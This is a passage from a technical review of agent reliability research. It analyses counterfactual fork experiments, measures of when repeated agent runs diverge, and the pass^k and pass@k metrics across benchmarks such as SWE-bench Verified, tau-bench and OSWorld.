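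For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The first search returned a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. The agent could then search for her name and find the party. If the passage is removed, the agent never learns whose party to look up. A single observation can determine what the agent can find later, even if it contains no part of the answer.

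Across 23,322 deletions, the median change was zero for answer quality, the number of searches, and how well the next search found the needed passages. The average changes were also small. The answer's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.02 after a deletion, and runs took 0.13 more turns.

The average changes were small, but the change in the answer's score varied widely between deletions, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Since this change can't be larger than 1 in either direction, at least 17% of the deletions must have come with a better or worse answer. The mean was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out, and because other deletions made no difference.

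It is unclear how much of that spread the deletions caused, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no control forks. They set the temperature to 0 and kept the hardware the same, and they expect the remaining noise to have little effect on conclusions drawn from so many observations. That is reasonable for the averages, where random gains and losses cancel, but less convincing for their estimate that about 37% of the passages helped the agent on balance. Noise makes some irrelevant passages look helpful, and a larger sample doesn't remove this error. Repeating the search with all ten passages in place would show how often noise alone changes the answer.

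The same problem affects the study's main conclusion. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each passage's effect on the run with its usefulness to a model that saw only that passage and the question. The correlation was only −0.026, but noise in either measure would pull a real correlation towards zero. Usefulness also barely varied, since only 3.3% of passages improved that model's answer. A check that instead used search-engine scores, which varied more, also found almost no correlation.

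To see how a passage redirects a search, the researchers looked at which names the agent carried into its next query. Names that were more common in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones appeared in that query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This supports the mechanism in the Hawaii example, but it was measured in the original runs, not in the runs with deletions. A further test of whether passages useful only to the agent supplied more of these names was inconclusive.

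Passages of this kind seemed more common in longer runs, rising from 22% when the run after deletion took two turns to 42% when it took four. But extra turns also raised a passage's measured effect, and this increase alone was large enough to produce the trend. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore reject the interpretation that longer searches depend more on single observations.

### Replacing one action

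The largest set of forks in which outcomes could change comes from a training method. Reinforcement learning usually gives a software agent a single pass-or-fail signal at the end of a run, which doesn't show which of up to 50 actions deserved credit. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forks to estimate how much individual actions contributed. Their agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 3,472 software tasks.

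After each run, the method selects up to four steps where the model was uncertain, favouring those that edit files or run shell commands. It restores the environment at each step, samples a different action, and lets the agent finish the task from there. The action's credit is

A = R(original run) − R(fork)

where R is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they fail. A is then 1 if only the original passed, −1 if only the fork passed, and 0 if both ended the same way.

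In one example, the agent read a test file at turn 3, found the numerical tolerance it needed to change, and solved the task. The fork opened the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance, and failed. In another, the original run's edit had a typo in an error message and failed, while a slightly different edit in the fork passed. Li and colleagues caution that one pair of continuations can't establish what an action caused, because the agent also samples all its later actions.

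In 12% of their 20,000 recorded forks, the replacement action was immediately invalid. In another 46%, the action was valid but the fork failed. The average A for these forks was 0.40, which means that 40% of the corresponding original runs had passed. In the remaining 42%, the fork passed and the average A was −0.05, which means that 5% of the originals had failed. Among forks with a valid replacement, about 66% of the original runs passed, compared with about 48% of the forks. The outcome differed in 23% of these pairs. Only the original passed in 21%, and only the fork passed in 2%.

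That imbalance is evidence that the actions mattered, because chance alone should produce gains and losses about equally often. But the method excludes the action the model had chosen, so the replacement is often one the model was less likely to choose, and the result doesn't show that a typical deviation is harmful. Errors in restoring the environment could also exaggerate the loss, because they would affect only the forks, although Li and colleagues had removed tasks whose reference solution gave inconsistent test results in three reruns. The loss could also be exaggerated because the method selects steps using information from the whole run, so the selected steps may not be representative.

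There were no control forks that repeated the original action, so the 23% combines the effect of the new action with chance in everything that followed. Another experiment gives a rough idea of their combined size. In 300 runs, Li and colleagues tried four replacement actions per step, and the agent sampled all later actions again. A fork's outcome disagreed with the original's 21% of the time on average at the steps their method preferred, compared with 11% at steps chosen at random from those where the model was sufficiently uncertain. Chance may matter more at the preferred steps, so the gap of 10 percentage points can't be attributed entirely to the new action.

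The training results suggest that the comparisons contain useful information about actions. With equal time on the same hardware, training with forks reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7% for training on final outcomes alone. In a shorter test, giving credit to individual actions reached 36.2%, against 34.4% for using the forks only to replace failed training runs with successful ones. However, forks took up 133 of the 321 processor-hours in the main training run. When Li and colleagues simulated restoring and replaying environments taking four times as long, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

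## When do repeated runs part, and how alike do they remain?

Forks show what follows from one chosen step, but researchers have to rebuild the environment for each one. Rerunning the whole task from the start is simpler, and researchers have done it tens of thousands of times. The results show when runs usually diverge and how similar they remain, although both findings depend heavily on the measure used.

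### Six measures, and what length does to them

| Measure | Definition | Effect of length alone |
|---|---|---|
| First differing token | Position of the earliest token at which two trajectories differ | None, once runs are long enough to part |
| First differing action | Earliest step at which two runs act differently | None, once runs are long enough to part |
| Distinct sequences | Number of different action sequences among N runs of a task | Rises towards N |
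| Agreement at a step | Share of pairs of runs that take the same action at step t | None at a given step |
| Edit distance | Edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the longer length | Little or none |
| Variation in step count | Spread in the number of steps, divided by the mean or the maximum | Falls |

The last column assumes that runs disagree equally often at every step, and that one disagreement doesn't make the next more likely. Nothing compounds under these assumptions, yet the number of distinct sequences still rises. If two runs agree at each step with probability a, they match throughout a task of T steps with probability

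a^T

With a = 0.95, that is 77% for 5 steps, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50.

Suppose an agent takes its usual action 97.4% of the time at every step and one alternative the other 2.6%, so two runs choose the same action at a given step with probability 0.95. Ten runs then produce on average 2.1 distinct action sequences on a task of 5 steps, 4.8 on a task of 20 and 8.1 on a task of 50. The count rises even though the probabilities are the same at every step, so a rising count is not evidence that early differences cause later ones.

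If measured edit distances grew with task length, that would be a better sign of compounding. The two runs in this example differ at about 5% of positions at any length, so their edit distance stays at or just below 0.05.

Relative variation in step count should fall as tasks get longer. When a total is the sum of many independent parts, its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of parts. A task ten times as long would then have about a third as much spread relative to its mean.

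### The first differing token

The two Django runs came from a set of 60,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE (Qwen3-32B with further training on software tasks), and Mistral's much larger Devstral 2. Each model attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with every combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the value the model's developers recommend).

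In the minimal scaffold, the median pair of DeepSWE runs diverged at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Tokens are counted from the end of the shared prompt, and the medians exclude pairs that never diverged. Bjarnason and colleagues report that runs typically first differ within the first 1% of the trajectory.

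If a mismatch were equally likely at every token, a median of 5 tokens to the first mismatch would imply a rate of about 13% per token, and a median of 56 about 1.2%. On that assumption, switching off sampling cut the rate tenfold for DeepSWE. This only delays the first difference, because the runs averaged about 31 tool calls each and contained far more than 56 tokens. Benchmark scores also varied about as much across repeated evaluations at temperature 0 as with sampling.

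Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer trajectories have more variable outcomes. They argue that the effects of the first difference cascade because every later token depends on a different context. This is a reasonable expectation, but they did not test it by comparing long tasks with short ones. The position of the first differing token can't replace that comparison, because most pairs of runs diverge within a few dozen tokens regardless of task length. It also doesn't show how many pairs went on to issue the same commands.

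### The first differing action

Mehta looked at actions instead, using 200 questions from HotpotQA. The agent had one tool to search for document titles, one to retrieve a document, and one to submit the answer. Four models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7. Mehta also gave the same models 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each at temperature 0.5, with a shell as the only tool.

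| Model | Mean steps, HotpotQA | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Correlation between steps and sequences | Mean steps, SWE-bench | Variation in step count, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.54 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.74 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

On HotpotQA, Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The average across all four models was 18.8%, which implies about 15% for Gemini. The rate of early divergence therefore depends on the model and is not fixed by the agent loop. Mehta's explanation is that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run.

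The step at which runs diverge also depends on which differences are counted. In a second analysis of 100 questions, pairs of Claude's runs agreed 74% of the time at step 2. For agreement to average 74%, some runs must have disagreed on at least 26 of those questions, but the earlier figure of 4 to 6% amounts to only 8 to 12 of all 200 questions. The two results must therefore define an action differently. Probably one compares only the choice of tool, while the other also compares the search text. By the stricter measure, pairs of Llama's runs agreed 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3.

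The correlations in the table show that questions with longer runs also tended to have more distinct sequences. Mehta interprets longer paths as a sign of backtracking and uncertainty, and adds that each extra step is another opportunity to diverge. The second point is the a^T effect, which doesn't require compounding. The number of distinct sequences is also tied to length by definition, because two runs with different numbers of steps always count as different sequences. If three runs out of ten need an extra search, both the mean length and the number of sequences go up. Harder questions could also raise both. We would therefore expect roughly these correlations even if early differences had no effect on later steps.

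The software tasks show that models with longer runs are not always more variable. Claude took five times as many steps as GPT-5 and varied less, while Llama took about half as many steps as Claude and varied most. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show how one model's variation changes when its task gets longer. The models ranked in the same order by variation on HotpotQA, which Mehta takes as a sign that consistency is a stable property of a model. Four models would keep the same order by chance one time in 24.

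Within each model, step counts varied proportionally more on the longer tasks. Claude's varied by 8.2% on HotpotQA and by 17.7% on the software tasks, which took ten times as many steps. Llama's variation rose from 22.1% to 68.9%, with runs six times as long. If steps varied independently, the percentage should have fallen to about a third of its HotpotQA value for Claude and two fifths for Llama. Something therefore made whole runs long or short, and an early choice that commits the agent to a long or a short approach would have that effect. But the two kinds of task differ in more than length. An agent with ten paragraphs to read soon has nothing left to look up, whereas an agent working on software can always run another test or give up early.

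### Temperature and actions

Lowering the temperature had a clearer effect on actions than on tokens. Mehta ran 20 of the questions five times each at several temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of distinct action sequences per question from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, so each of these two models used the same sequence in all five runs of a question. The average fell from 1.6 to 1.4 for GPT-5 and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points for any of these four models. An older model, GPT-4o, gained nine points at temperature 0.

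The samples are small, and Llama had slightly fewer sequences at temperature 0.3 than at 0. But together with the token results, they suggest that numerical noise often changes an agent's wording without changing which tools it calls. This also depends on the task. In a five-step search with three tools, a change in wording has few chances to affect the agent's actions. By contrast, the small Qwen3 model in Gonuguntla's control forks nearly always departed from its original commands at temperature 0.

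The temperature setting does not always take effect. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in over 99% of runs. Mehta found that the service sampled properly only after a second setting, top-p, was set below 1. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, in this case 95%. If Mehta had not caught the problem, Gemini would have looked like the most consistent model in the study.

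### Same tools, different arguments

Yagubyan's office tasks, with ten tools, allow more varied behaviour than searching a document collection, where an agent can do little besides search and read. Across the 1,140 runs, all at temperature 1.0, Yagubyan scored the order of the tools separately from their arguments. The tool score, which is 1 minus the edit distance between two lists of tool names, averaged 0.87. For the argument score, Yagubyan paired the calls by position and divided the number of argument values they shared by the number of distinct values across both calls. This score averaged 0.69.

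Yagubyan concludes that agents learn stable procedures and vary in how they fill in the details. The pattern held for all six models, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose two calls create a calendar event with the same title, date and start time but different durations. They share three of five distinct values, so this one difference lowers the score to 0.6. A contact lookup has only one argument, so a difference in capitalization alone lowers the score to 0. Calls to different tools at the same position also score 0, so some of the variation in tool order also lowers the argument score.

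The wording of the request affected consistency more clearly. Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The tool score averaged 0.79 on these tasks and 0.89 on the others, while the argument score averaged 0.52 and 0.72. Five of the six models had average tool scores between 0.87 and 0.92. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.71 overall and 0.54 on the vague tasks. Llama models were the least consistent in both Mehta's and Yagubyan's comparisons, though the two comparisons used different versions of Llama.

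When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore recommends monitoring only the first two tool calls of a deployed agent. But these runs averaged only two or three calls, so most of their chances to diverge were in the first two steps. The figure gives little reason to expect that runs of 50 or 100 steps would diverge as early, or that monitoring could stop after step 2.

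### Outcomes, actions and resources

Two runs can also be alike in one respect and different in another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore score outcomes, actions and resources separately. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, and from the airline part of τ-bench. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature to 0 for models that allow users to set it.

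The table gives the four formulas and the lowest and highest scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public results page. In the formulas, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

| Aspect | Score | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | 1 − edit distance | 0.58–0.78 |
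| Resources | exp(−CV) | 0.68–0.81 |

The outcome score is 1 if all runs of a task succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs per task, the range from 0.55 to 0.87 means that two runs of the same task ended the same way about 72 to 92% of the time. If every run had an even chance of success, two runs would end the same way 50% of the time. The score would then average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs will split unevenly by chance.

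Older figures for this score are not comparable with current ones. The first version of the formula overestimated the variance by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, so any task without a unanimous result received a 0 and the averages came out much lower. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the mistake after four readers noticed it.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring order. Every agent scored 0.09 to 0.19 higher for consistency in the mix of actions than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern because agents choose similar kinds of actions but vary the order.

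Reordering is only one possible cause of the gap between the mix and sequence scores, because the two formulas react differently to the same change. Suppose one run searches eight times and then edits twice, while another searches six times and then edits four times. The order is the same in both, but the mix scores about 0.97 and the sequence scores 0.80, since two of the ten actions need replacing. That gap of 0.17 is as large as most of the measured gaps. A clearer test would be to shuffle each run's actions at random and check how far the sequence score falls.

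For resources, CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls, divided by the mean. Scores from 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to a typical spread of about 21 to 39% of the mean. On GAIA, resource use became less consistent on harder tasks for most models, and Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on these tasks. The hardest GAIA tasks need six or more steps and the easiest need one or two, so this also suggests that relative variation does not shrink with length. However, difficulty and length rise together across these levels, so their effects are hard to separate. Outcomes became more consistent with difficulty for some models and less consistent for others.

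Agents seem to repeat themselves less in open-ended environments. An earlier set of figures, which covers fewer agents than the current tracker, reports each benchmark separately. Scores for the order of actions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and from 0.49 to 0.73 in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*. Scores for resources ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 on τ-bench and from 0.54 to 0.69 on GAIA. One would expect this difference, because each airline task has a single correct end state, while web results change. The GAIA figures may have shifted since, because the group later fixed faults in the GAIA scaffold, including several that let the agent find the answers.

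Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to more capable models having more solution paths open to them. A weak model can also be consistent because it fails nearly every time. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome score of 0.76 on the airline tasks.

### Repeating an approach or having one

Comparing runs of the same task can't show whether an agent approaches different tasks in the same way. One agent might always reproduce a bug first, then edit the code, then run the tests. Another might follow that order on one task and start by editing on the next, but use the same order each time it repeats a given task. Both would look consistent across repeated runs, but a user could predict only the first agent's approach to a new task.

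In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 recorded runs of six older agents on software tasks. They described each run by 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of edits and tests, and the frequency of errors. They then trained a classifier to predict success from these features, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run. Two runs count as similar if the same features raise their predictions and the same features lower them. The similarity score is 1 for runs with the same pattern of influences and about 0 for runs with unrelated patterns.

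When Banerjee and Raichura compared all of an agent's runs, the three agents built on Llama models scored between 0.065 and 0.086. When they compared only runs of the same task, those agents scored between 0.305 and 0.348. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.833 in the first comparison and 0.807 in the second. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents repeat themselves on a given task but have no stable strategy across tasks, while Claude is consistent both within and across tasks.

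Any agent should score somewhat higher within tasks than across them, because two attempts at the same task share its difficulty and the amount of code to read, which affect most of the 12 features. Surprisingly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower within tasks (0.564) than across them (0.766). Its within-task score covers only the 60 tasks with at least three attempts, and these tasks may not be typical.

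The size of the gap between Claude and Llama depends on the classifier. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the scores no longer separated the Claude and GPT agents from the Llama ones. The original scores measure how similarly the classifier accounts for an agent's runs, and so only indirectly reflect how similarly the agent works. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.69. This means it rated a random successful run above a random failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the Llama agents also used the same scaffold, so its effect is hard to separate from the model's.

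The distinction doesn't depend on these numbers. An agent that gives the same answer to the same request every time may still be hard to predict on a new one. Using the same strategy for every task isn't always better either, because a one-line fix and a bug spread over many files may call for different approaches.

### Does agreement between runs predict success?

In Mehta's HotpotQA experiment, agents were much more likely to answer a question correctly when their runs agreed. Accuracy was between 82 and 87%, depending on the model, when ten runs produced at most two distinct sequences, and between 41 and 65% when they produced four or more. The simplest explanation is that hard questions make agents both less consistent and less accurate, so Mehta repeated the comparison among questions of similar difficulty, measured by the average accuracy of all four models on each question.

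On the 132 easy questions, three models were more accurate when they behaved consistently, by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but Claude showed no such advantage. On the 32 medium-difficulty questions, the advantage ranged from 6 to 34 points, but some groups contained only six to ten questions. On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they behaved consistently.

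That reversal has two causes. On hard questions, runs often agreed on a wrong answer. The scoring rule also rejected some correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had an ampersand. With a more lenient rule, all four models did better by 9 to 16 points on the hard questions where they were consistent.

Mehta also calculated the correlation between accuracy and the number of distinct sequences, adjusting for difficulty. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Squaring these values shows that the number of sequences is associated with about 24% of the remaining variation in accuracy for Gemini, less than 3% for GPT-5 and Llama, and almost none for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which left few failures to predict. That may be part of the reason, although GPT-5's accuracy was only two points lower.

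The adjustment is imperfect too. A question that is hard only for Gemini counts as fairly easy because the other three models raise the average, so some of Gemini's correlation may still reflect difficulty. The average also includes the results of the model under study, which makes the adjusted figures harder to interpret. Measuring difficulty from the other models alone would avoid this second problem.

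Disagreement between runs can help identify answers to distrust, whether or not it reflects difficulty. Mehta tested several measures of disagreement as predictors of a wrong majority answer, and the best measure for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini. These values are probably a little high, since Mehta chose the best measure on the same questions used to evaluate it. Agreement at step 2 alone had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, so an early difference in actions is a poor predictor of a wrong majority answer.

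Runs can follow more similar paths yet agree less often on the answer. On the first 100 questions, Llama's step counts varied less for questions that compare two things than for questions that chain several facts together, but its answers agreed less often (62% versus 77%). Its accuracy was still slightly higher on the comparisons (80% versus 76%).

Yagubyan's link between stable tool order and correct results has no comparable adjustment for difficulty. The scoring also creates some correlation, because a run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required. If three runs out of ten leave out a required call, both the consistency score and the success rate fall.

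Banerjee and Raichura report that Mehtiyev and Assunção found the association between long trajectories and failure largely reverses after controlling for task difficulty. Agents spend more steps on hard tasks, so long runs fail more often overall, even if extra steps on a given task do no harm.

Comparisons between agents give little reason to treat similar actions across runs as a substitute for measuring success. In Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agent (80.0%) has one of the lowest scores for similarity in the order of its actions, 0.63, while an agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.75.

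## What does the chance of succeeding on every attempt measure?

Similarity between runs' actions is a poor guide to success, so many researchers compare the runs' outcomes directly, using two measures. Pass@k, from research on code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as software with automated tests. A customer service agent usually gets only one attempt per customer. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

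### Estimating the two measures

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Then

pass^k = E[p^k]

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over tasks. For k = 1, both equal the mean success rate.

Researchers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, unbiased estimates are

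pass^k = E[C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass@k = 1 − E[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

If c of n runs succeed, the fraction of k-run sets that contain only successes is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Any particular set of k runs succeeds throughout with probability p^k, where p is the agent's chance of success on one run, so this fraction equals p^k on average. Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k gives too high a value on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, its chance of succeeding on both of two attempts is 0.25, but squaring the success rate from five runs gives 0.30 on average.

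Here is an example with three tasks and five runs of each:

| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0/10 = 0 | 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

A perfect record on one task can overstate how reliably an agent solves it. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even an agent with a true success rate of 74% has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

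### Equal and unequal tasks

The mean success rate sets limits on pass^k:

(pass^1)^k ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^1

The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Because x^k curves upward, the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. For k above 1, the two are equal only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Pass^k reaches the upper limit only if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

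These limits can be far apart. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.6^8, or 1.7%, while one that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 60%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't avoid the second agent's failures by choosing its tasks.

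The formula p^k has the same form as the independent-error baseline (1 − e)^T, but k counts separate attempts, while T counts steps within one attempt. Pass^k falls as k rises for any agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, even if the task takes a single step, so a steep fall is not evidence that errors compound during a run.

### The original τ-bench result

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a company policy. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the policy allows only the return or the exchange. The instructions lead to a single correct outcome. A run passes if the final database matches that outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the refund amount.

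In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues took the drop as a sign that agents were fragile. But if all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the tasks must have differed widely in difficulty. When Yao and colleagues ran every retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, they did find a broad range of success rates.

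Pass^1 and pass^8 together still leave a lot open. Two invented agents with nearly the same values for both could behave very differently:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success by task | 24% of tasks always, 76% of tasks 49% of the time | 70% of tasks 87.5% of the time, 30% of tasks never |
| pass^1 | 61% | 61% |
| pass^8 | 24% | 24% |
| pass^2 | 42% | 54% |
| pass@8 | over 99% | 70% |

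Agent X can solve almost every task if someone checks its work and lets it try again. Agent Y is fairly dependable on most tasks, but more attempts won't help it solve the rest.

What pass^k measures also depends on what varies between runs. In the main τ-bench experiments, the agent's temperature was 0 and the simulated customer's was 1, while the customer's goals and the database stayed the same. Much of the variation therefore probably began with the customer's wording. So pass^8 showed whether GPT-4o could handle eight versions of one customer's conversation, not eight kinds of customer. *τ-trait*, an extension with 218 tasks, adds more diverse customer behaviour. *CAST* (2026) applies the same definition of pass^k to both benchmarks.

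Pass^k also depends on how a benchmark decides that a run succeeded. Yao and colleagues note that a run can pass without the agent asking for the confirmation that the policy requires, as long as the database ends in the correct state. Runs can also fail because the task itself is faulty. In a sample of 40 failed GPT-4o runs, four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which Yao and colleagues then corrected. An unsolvable task adds nothing to pass^1 or pass^k but makes the tasks look more unequal in difficulty, so flawed tasks can account for part of the gap between a measured pass^k and its equal-difficulty value.

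### Separating runs from tasks

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the results of repeated runs on one task have variance p(1 − p). Averaging this over tasks gives the variance between runs of the same task:

E[p(1 − p)] = E[p] − E[p²] = pass^1 − pass^2

The variance between tasks, which reflects differences in difficulty, is

E[p²] − (E[p])² = pass^2 − (pass^1)²

The variance between runs and the variance between tasks add up to the total variance, pass^1 × (1 − pass^1). In the three-task example, the total of 0.24 consists of 0.17 between runs and 0.07 between tasks. For Agent X, the parts are 0.19 and 0.05, and for Agent Y they are 0.08 and 0.16. Two runs per task are enough to estimate the split, but the estimate is rough unless there are many tasks.

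The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is twice the variance between runs, or 2(pass^1 − pass^2). That is 38% for Agent X and 15% for Agent Y. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome score, the average of (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2).

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) uses a different summary, the ratio of pass^3 to pass^1, which is the chance that two more runs succeed after one success. The paper translates the tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into five languages used in Southeast Asia. Across three models working in English, mean pass^1 was 0.62 and the mean ratio was 0.66. If all tasks were equally hard, the ratio would be only 0.38.

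Tasks that never succeed don't affect this ratio, because they add nothing to either number. A weak model can therefore get a high ratio by reliably solving a few easy tasks. When the conversation, tools and databases were all in the other languages, Qwen3-235B had the lowest success rate but the highest ratio (0.63), while Kimi K2.5 had the highest success rate but the lowest ratio (0.59). Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success and consistency separately.

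### Results from 2026

Several recent studies allow the same comparison with equally hard tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues studied 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used the OSWorld benchmark to test agents that control a desktop computer. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added a banking domain to τ-bench, with 97 tasks and about 700 documents that the agent must search for policies and tools.

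| Agent and benchmark | pass^1 | k | pass^k | pass^k if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 57.6% | 3 | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 70.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 50.8% | 3 | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Best results, τ-Banking | 25.5% | 4 | 13.4% | 0.4% |

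In every row, pass^k is well above its equal-difficulty value, so differences between tasks account for much of the failure. Rows with different k are not directly comparable.

In the software results, pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, was 52.9% for DeepSWE and 76.2% for Devstral 2. Over five attempts, DeepSWE would be expected to solve about 16% of tasks every time, solve 37% some of the time, and never solve 47%. The corresponding shares for Devstral 2 are 49%, 27% and 24%.

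Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from such gaps that stronger models are more consistent, but the scaffold also matters. The Devstral 2 figures above come from their minimal scaffold. In the more elaborate R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0, Devstral 2 averaged 35.4%, and five attempts raised this by 24.9 points. DeepSWE started from almost the same average in that scaffold and gained 18.5 points.

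They also call pass@k and pass^k optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance, but a single run of the whole benchmark is likely to score well inside those bounds. DeepSWE's ten scores in R2E-Gym ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, while its pass^k was 15.5% and its pass@k was 52.9%. To score 15.5% in a single run, the agent would have to fail nearly all the tasks it solves only some of the time.

Most of the problem on the banking tasks was that agents rarely solved them at all, although Shi and colleagues describe a sharp loss of reliability over repeated attempts. The best single-run result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2, and even when the researchers put the necessary documents into the context, the best success rate was 39.7%. No agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. If the same agent produced both the 25.5% and the 13.4%, three more attempts at a task after a successful run had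 a 53% chance of all succeeding. If all the tasks were equally hard, that chance would be under 2%.

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) reported that published frontier results on these tasks were still around 25%. The paper studies agents that learn from feedback after deployment and adapts the interpretation of pass^k to its own protocol. If an agent remembers earlier attempts, its success rate can change from one run to the next, and the formulas for independent runs no longer apply.

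### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so about 42% had mixed results.

The ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k is the chance of another success after k successes. On tasks it had solved in every earlier run, the GPT-5 agent succeeded about 89% of the time in runs 2 and 3, and about 97% of the time in runs 4 through 10. The rate rose because tasks with mixed results dropped out of this group, leaving the ones the agent solves reliably, not because the agent was improving.

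To find the causes of the mixed results, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the conditions and ran each task three times. In one experiment, they rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria more explicitly, using information from the evaluation script.

| Agent | pass^1, original | pass^3, original | pass^1, clarified | pass^3, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.454 | 0.681 | 0.576 |
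| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.731 | 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.555 | 0.382 |

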